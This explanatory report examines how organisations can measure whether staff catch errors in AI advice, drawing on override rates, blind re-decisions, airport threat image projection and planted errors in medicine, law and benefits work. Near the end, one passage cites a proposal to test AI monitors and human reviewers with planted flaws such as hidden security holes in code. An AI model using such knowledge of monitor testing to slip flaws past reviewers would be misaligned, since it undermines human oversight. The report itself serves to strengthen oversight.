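| Appeals, complaints and other later outcomes | Some of the mistakes | The mistakes nobody challenged |

Outcomes are usually one-sided evidence of mistakes. People appeal when a caseworker wrongly refuses them a benefit, but seldom when she wrongly grants one. A judge may hear that a defendant she released has offended again, but she will never know whether a defendant she detained would have done so.

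*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams review such signals weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a software update. They would look for clusters of overrides, changes in the time staff spend on the AI's output, and reports of near misses. Telling a real change from chance is hard. A burst of overrides after an update may mean the tool has got worse, or only that staff dislike the new layout.

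### What an override rate leaves open

Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no claims and caseworkers override it on 5%. The caseworkers could decide anywhere from 850 to 950 claims correctly, depending on how many of the 50 overrides are right.

The override rate does limit how many errors staff can have caught. If they override 50 recommendations, they caught at most 50 of the 100 errors, so at least 50 got through. But a manager can work this out only if she knows how often the tool errs on her own office's claims, and the supplier's error rate may come from a different mix of cases.

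She can learn more by asking experienced colleagues to decide some claims again without seeing the AI's advice or the original decision. Suppose they redo all 50 overrides and one in five of the 950 acceptances. They find that 35 overrides were right and 15 wrong, and that the AI was wrong in 13 of the 190 acceptances they redid. Multiplying 13 by five gives an estimate of about 65 missed errors across all the acceptances. So the office caught about 35 of 100 wrong recommendations and accepted about 885 of 900 correct ones.

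This audit requires 240 extra decisions and still gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors caught. With a sample of 190, the true number of missed errors could easily be between 35 and 95, so the office may have caught as few as 27% of the AI's errors or as many as half. The colleagues can also be mistaken.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before they see the AI's. A hospital could then track how often the clinician and the AI are both wrong, and how many of the clinicians' errors the AI catches. If the first figure rises or the second falls, the pair is losing the benefit of having two opinions. The override rate would not show this, because a clinician who makes the same mistake as the AI does not override it.

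### False weapons in airport scans

An employer can plant errors itself so that it knows the right answer in advance. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection (TIP), which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. TIP tests screeners' attention to images rather than their use of AI advice, but reviewers looking for occasional errors in AI output have a similar task.

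In the most common version, the software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, she sees a message that the item was fake and examines the bag again without it. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message with the item she missed. Another version inserts a complete scan of a bag that isn't there, which works only if she can't see the conveyor belt.

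The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed conditions for TIP. The screener must get no hint that a false image is coming. She logs in under her own identifier, and the system must be able to keep her results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. The version on EUR-Lex (2023) also requires employers to evaluate each screener every six months, tell her the result and use it to plan her training. TIP can replace six hours of classroom or computer training per half-year if the library holds at least 6,000 images and she spends at least a third of her working time on the equipment.

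According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, American rules required airport security directors to review TIP results every month. Screeners who fell below a secret target had to retrain. But nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines couldn't run the software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, had no regular process for noticing the gaps. It later fixed the reporting, analysed the data and concluded that TIP kept screeners vigilant but was of little use for designing their training.

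Planted errors serve in large part to keep checkers vigilant. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and an airport screener may never see a real bomb in her career. Airports usually plant fake threats in 1% to 4% of bags so that she has something to find and learns how well she is doing. If AI tools come to err only once in several hundred answers, the people who check them will tend to miss those errors too.

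### How many tests it takes to judge someone

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones, using about 1.2 million images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough to compare groups. If the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and ideally above 0.9.

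On average, the screeners needed 125 images each for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The number rises steeply because, under the standard formula, the images required are proportional to r / (1 − r), where r is the reliability. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore multiplies them by

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 3.9

Screeners saw an average of 345 images in half a year, enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9. Telling screeners apart also became harder over time, because by the last half-year most of them scored so well that they differed little. A reliability of 0.9 would then have taken 728 images, more than any of them had seen. Their scores may have improved because they became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the images.

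The same arithmetic favours testing departments before individuals. Suppose a caseworker catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Her score is 60%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 14 percentage points

If a caseworker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so her manager can't tell whether she is careless or careful. If a department catches 600 of 1,000, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. At 20 planted errors per person per year, a department of 50 caseworkers would reach 1,000 in a year, while one caseworker would need two and a half years to reach 50.

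CASRA's *Science Security* (2024), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that compared two work settings using 669,168 decisions on planted images by 1,706 airport screeners. A benefits office could likewise use planted errors to compare two review screens, or teams handling 30 and 40 claims a day. An average can still hide one person who catches nothing, though someone who misses 45 of 50 planted errors would stand out even in a small test.

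### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors are useful only if people who catch them also catch real ones. Buser and colleagues checked this against 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their TIP scores. An airport can therefore use TIP to rank screeners or follow a trend, but it shouldn't expect someone who scores 90% to find 90% of real weapons.

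Unrealistic planted images are part of the problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 planted images. In 34% of the images, the item looked wrongly placed or appeared somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot such flaws can raise her score without getting better at finding weapons.

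Errors planted in AI advice could be too easy to recognise. A solicitor, for example, would soon notice if the invented cases her firm planted all had oddly neat names. The firm would do better to collect mistakes its tool has actually made and plant those.

TIP scores also reward suspicion, because they measure the share of planted items that a screener reports. Someone who reported every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarm rates from their data. Testing reliance on AI with planted errors alone would train staff to distrust the tool, so an office would also need cases in which the AI's advice is correct but surprising, to see whether staff accept it.

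### Planting errors in medicine and law

Unlike a false image of a gun on a screen, a planted error in a prescription can hurt someone. If a GP's software deliberately suggested the wrong antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, it would have to reveal the error as soon as she signed the prescription and before the pharmacy received it. By then, she might have told the patient what to take, and she might still remember the false advice as true. The patient could also reasonably object that the practice had put him at risk to assess his doctor. In a law firm, a planted citation could slip into a court filing, which is the breach that verification duties exist to prevent.

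Planting errors in invented cases is safer than giving false advice about real ones. A benefits office could add a fictional claim with a wrong recommendation to a caseworker's queue, and no real person's payment would depend on the decision. Radiology departments and document review teams could attach wrong recommendations to old files whose correct answers they already know. This doesn't work for a GP who sees patients in person.

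Professionals can work under planted tests, as some forensic analysts have. The Houston Forensic Science Center began putting mock evidence into its analysts' ordinary caseload in 2015. By the end of 2018 analysts had completed about 900 of these tests and recognised only 51 as fakes. The centre had to prepare realistic evidence, create convincing paperwork and keep the results out of real prosecutions, which takes staff that a small practice doesn't have.

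Frequent planting of errors also changes the behavior it is meant to measure. If a tool errs in 1% of cases and a manager adds errors to another 2%, staff meet three times as many errors as they otherwise would. Checking becomes more worthwhile, so they may catch more real errors, but they may also reject more good advice. The office can't assume they will stay alert once the planting stops.

Several proposals would extend the idea to AI oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI developers report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that companies must test directly, including its timing and the ways it can fail. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) plants known errors to test an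 AI system's judgement, and cautions that anyone applying the method to patient care must first validate it on clinical cases.

No published trial seems to have planted AI errors in live medical or legal work. The closest evidence comes from experiments like the Pakistani trial, in which physicians knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting.

### AI use the employer can't see

Employers can use audits and planted errors only on the tools they control. Unapproved use is hard to count because people have to admit to it. The broadest academic survey, by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's rules on it, and 57% said they had hidden their use.

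Figures for particular professions come mostly from companies with something to sell:

- **Clinicians.** Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI tools to hospitals, surveyed more than 500 American health workers and administrators in December 2025. Nearly 20% had used an unauthorised AI tool, and about 10% had done so for direct patient care.
- **Lawyers.** In a 2025 survey by the legal software company 8am, 31% of lawyers and other legal staff used generative AI at work, but only 21% said their firm did. Some of this gap is probably unapproved use. In many firms there is nothing to approve it under, since nearly half of the law-firm respondents in a survey cited by Williams had no AI policy.
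- **Civil servants.** Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, sponsored by Google, reported that where public bodies gave staff little support, about two thirds of keen AI users relied on personal accounts and 70% used AI without their manager's knowledge.

These surveys define unapproved use differently, so nobody can use them to rank the professions. People may also underreport behaviour that could get them dismissed, while a vendor benefits from making the problem look large. An official survey that promised anonymity and asked all three groups the same questions would be cheap and more informative.

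A ban makes AI use riskier to admit but no less useful. Suppose 60 caseworkers use a chatbot through their office's software. The office bans it, and 30 stop while the other 30 continue on their phones. The ban has halved AI use, but the office's logs now show none. The 30 who continue get no warnings, no second reader and no planted errors, and they may be pasting claimants' medical details into a consumer product. Whether the ban has helped depends on how good the advice was and what the 30 who stopped do instead.

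An employer that supplies an approved tool can see some of the AI use that would otherwise be hidden. It can then keep logs, have staff record their own view first, and sign a contract that protects confidential data. But staff will use the approved tool only if it is about as good as the one on their phone. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, the most common reason for using unauthorised tools was that they made work faster.

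### Advice that nobody asked for

A decision not to consult the tool leaves no record. If the GP's log has no query about an antibiotic, she may have known the answer, forgotten that the tool existed, or asked a chatbot on her phone. Few professional questions have an outside record like the pharmacy reports in Kentucky's opioid database, so when a solicitor wonders about a deadline and decides not to look it up, nobody else knows.

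An employer can estimate what people miss by running the AI silently on every case and comparing its answers with their decisions. Penda did this in Kenya for the clinical officers who received no alerts. The comparison shows how often the AI's advice would have differed from the person's decision, but not whether the person would have followed it.

Silent running can leave a hospital with a record that its software spotted a tumour the radiologist missed and that nobody told her. The patient's lawyer would certainly ask for that record. A hospital that tests a tool this way therefore needs a rule for when to tell the radiologist what the tool has found, and fear of such records may discourage some hospitals from testing at all.

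### What closer monitoring costs

A log of the questions a professional asks an AI tool shows what she doesn't know, and it also contains patients' or clients' confidential information. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability while creating privacy risks. A junior doctor may not ask a basic question if her supervisor can read it, which would be a loss because AI tools often answer basic questions best. She may ask it on her phone instead, so monitoring can increase the unapproved use it is supposed to reveal.

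Professional independence matters most for judges. A ministry that could see how often each judge departed from an AI recommendation could pressure those who did so most often. In 2019 France addressed a related danger by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour. A court system could avoid the pressure on individual judges by publishing only figures for whole courts, which are also more reliable than figures for each judge.

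If a caseworker takes 30 seconds to record her own view on each of 1,000 claims a year, she spends more than eight hours on it. That is little time for a benefits office but irritating for someone who is already behind, and she may start typing the first thing that comes to mind.

People also adapt to whatever their manager counts. They will leave files open while doing something else if she counts minutes per file, and override trivial points if she expects some overrides. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for planted guns that look artificial. Monitoring alone may also achieve little. A 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, found no evidence that it improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress.

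### Supervising the organisation's own controls

Given these costs and the statistics, a regulator will learn more by examining how an organisation checks itself than by examining individual decisions. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave this approach its usual name in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each organisation to analyse its own risks, design controls and show that they work, rather than prescribing steps, such as two readers for every mammogram, or setting a result, such as a maximum error rate. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this suits problems where the regulator can't easily measure results and where organisations differ too much for one set of steps. Both conditions apply to reliance on AI advice.

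Food safety is the main example. Under American rules, a fish processor must work out where contamination could occur, set limits such as a maximum storage temperature, check that they are met, and record what it does when something goes wrong. Inspectors review the plan and the records, and don't need to test every fish.

A benefits office could have a similar duty. It would list the decisions in which wrong AI advice could do serious harm, explain how staff are supposed to catch that advice, and use blind second decisions or fictional claims to test whether they do. It would also have to look for unapproved use of AI and for good advice that staff reject. An inspector would ask what the tests found and what the office changed afterwards. If staff caught 40% of planted errors in March and 42% in September, the office would have to explain why it had kept the same caseloads and screen.

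Critics object that organisations will produce the documents and change nothing. Williams finds this pattern in New York's courts, whose official guidance calls for training, checklists and careful review in place of evidence about the tools. Approval by the courts' technology division means that an AI tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular legal task. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge a similar criticism of ethics checklists, that people who tick every box may believe they have met the requirement.

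Evidence from other fields only partly supports the critics. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American state laws that required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry out the plans. Factories under these laws still cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, though the effect apparently lasted only about six years. Planning can make managers notice cheap improvements, and the gains shrink once those improvements have been made.

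Empty paperwork is less likely if the organisation has to report a result, such as the share of planted errors its staff caught, and if outsiders sometimes run the test. Outside tests matter because an organisation's own tests can overstate how well its staff perform. According to GAO, TSA found in 2015 that one of its own covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably higher than screeners' true performance. TSA then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

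The results must also reach someone who can act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security restricted who could see the findings of covert tests of airport screening in September 2025. The department's inspector general complained that he could no longer discuss them properly with TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problems. A hospital might be just as reluctant to circulate proof that its doctors miss half of an AI tool's errors, particularly if patients' lawyers could obtain it. Regulators could encourage honest testing by promising not to punish a poor first result if the organisation acts on it.

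Small practices see too few planted errors to measure how well they catch them. A solicitor who works alone might face two a year, so her score would be close to worthless. But if a professional body sent two realistic test files to each of 500 such solicitors, it would have 1,000 results. It could then tell the profession which kinds of AI error its members miss, though it would still know little about any one solicitor.
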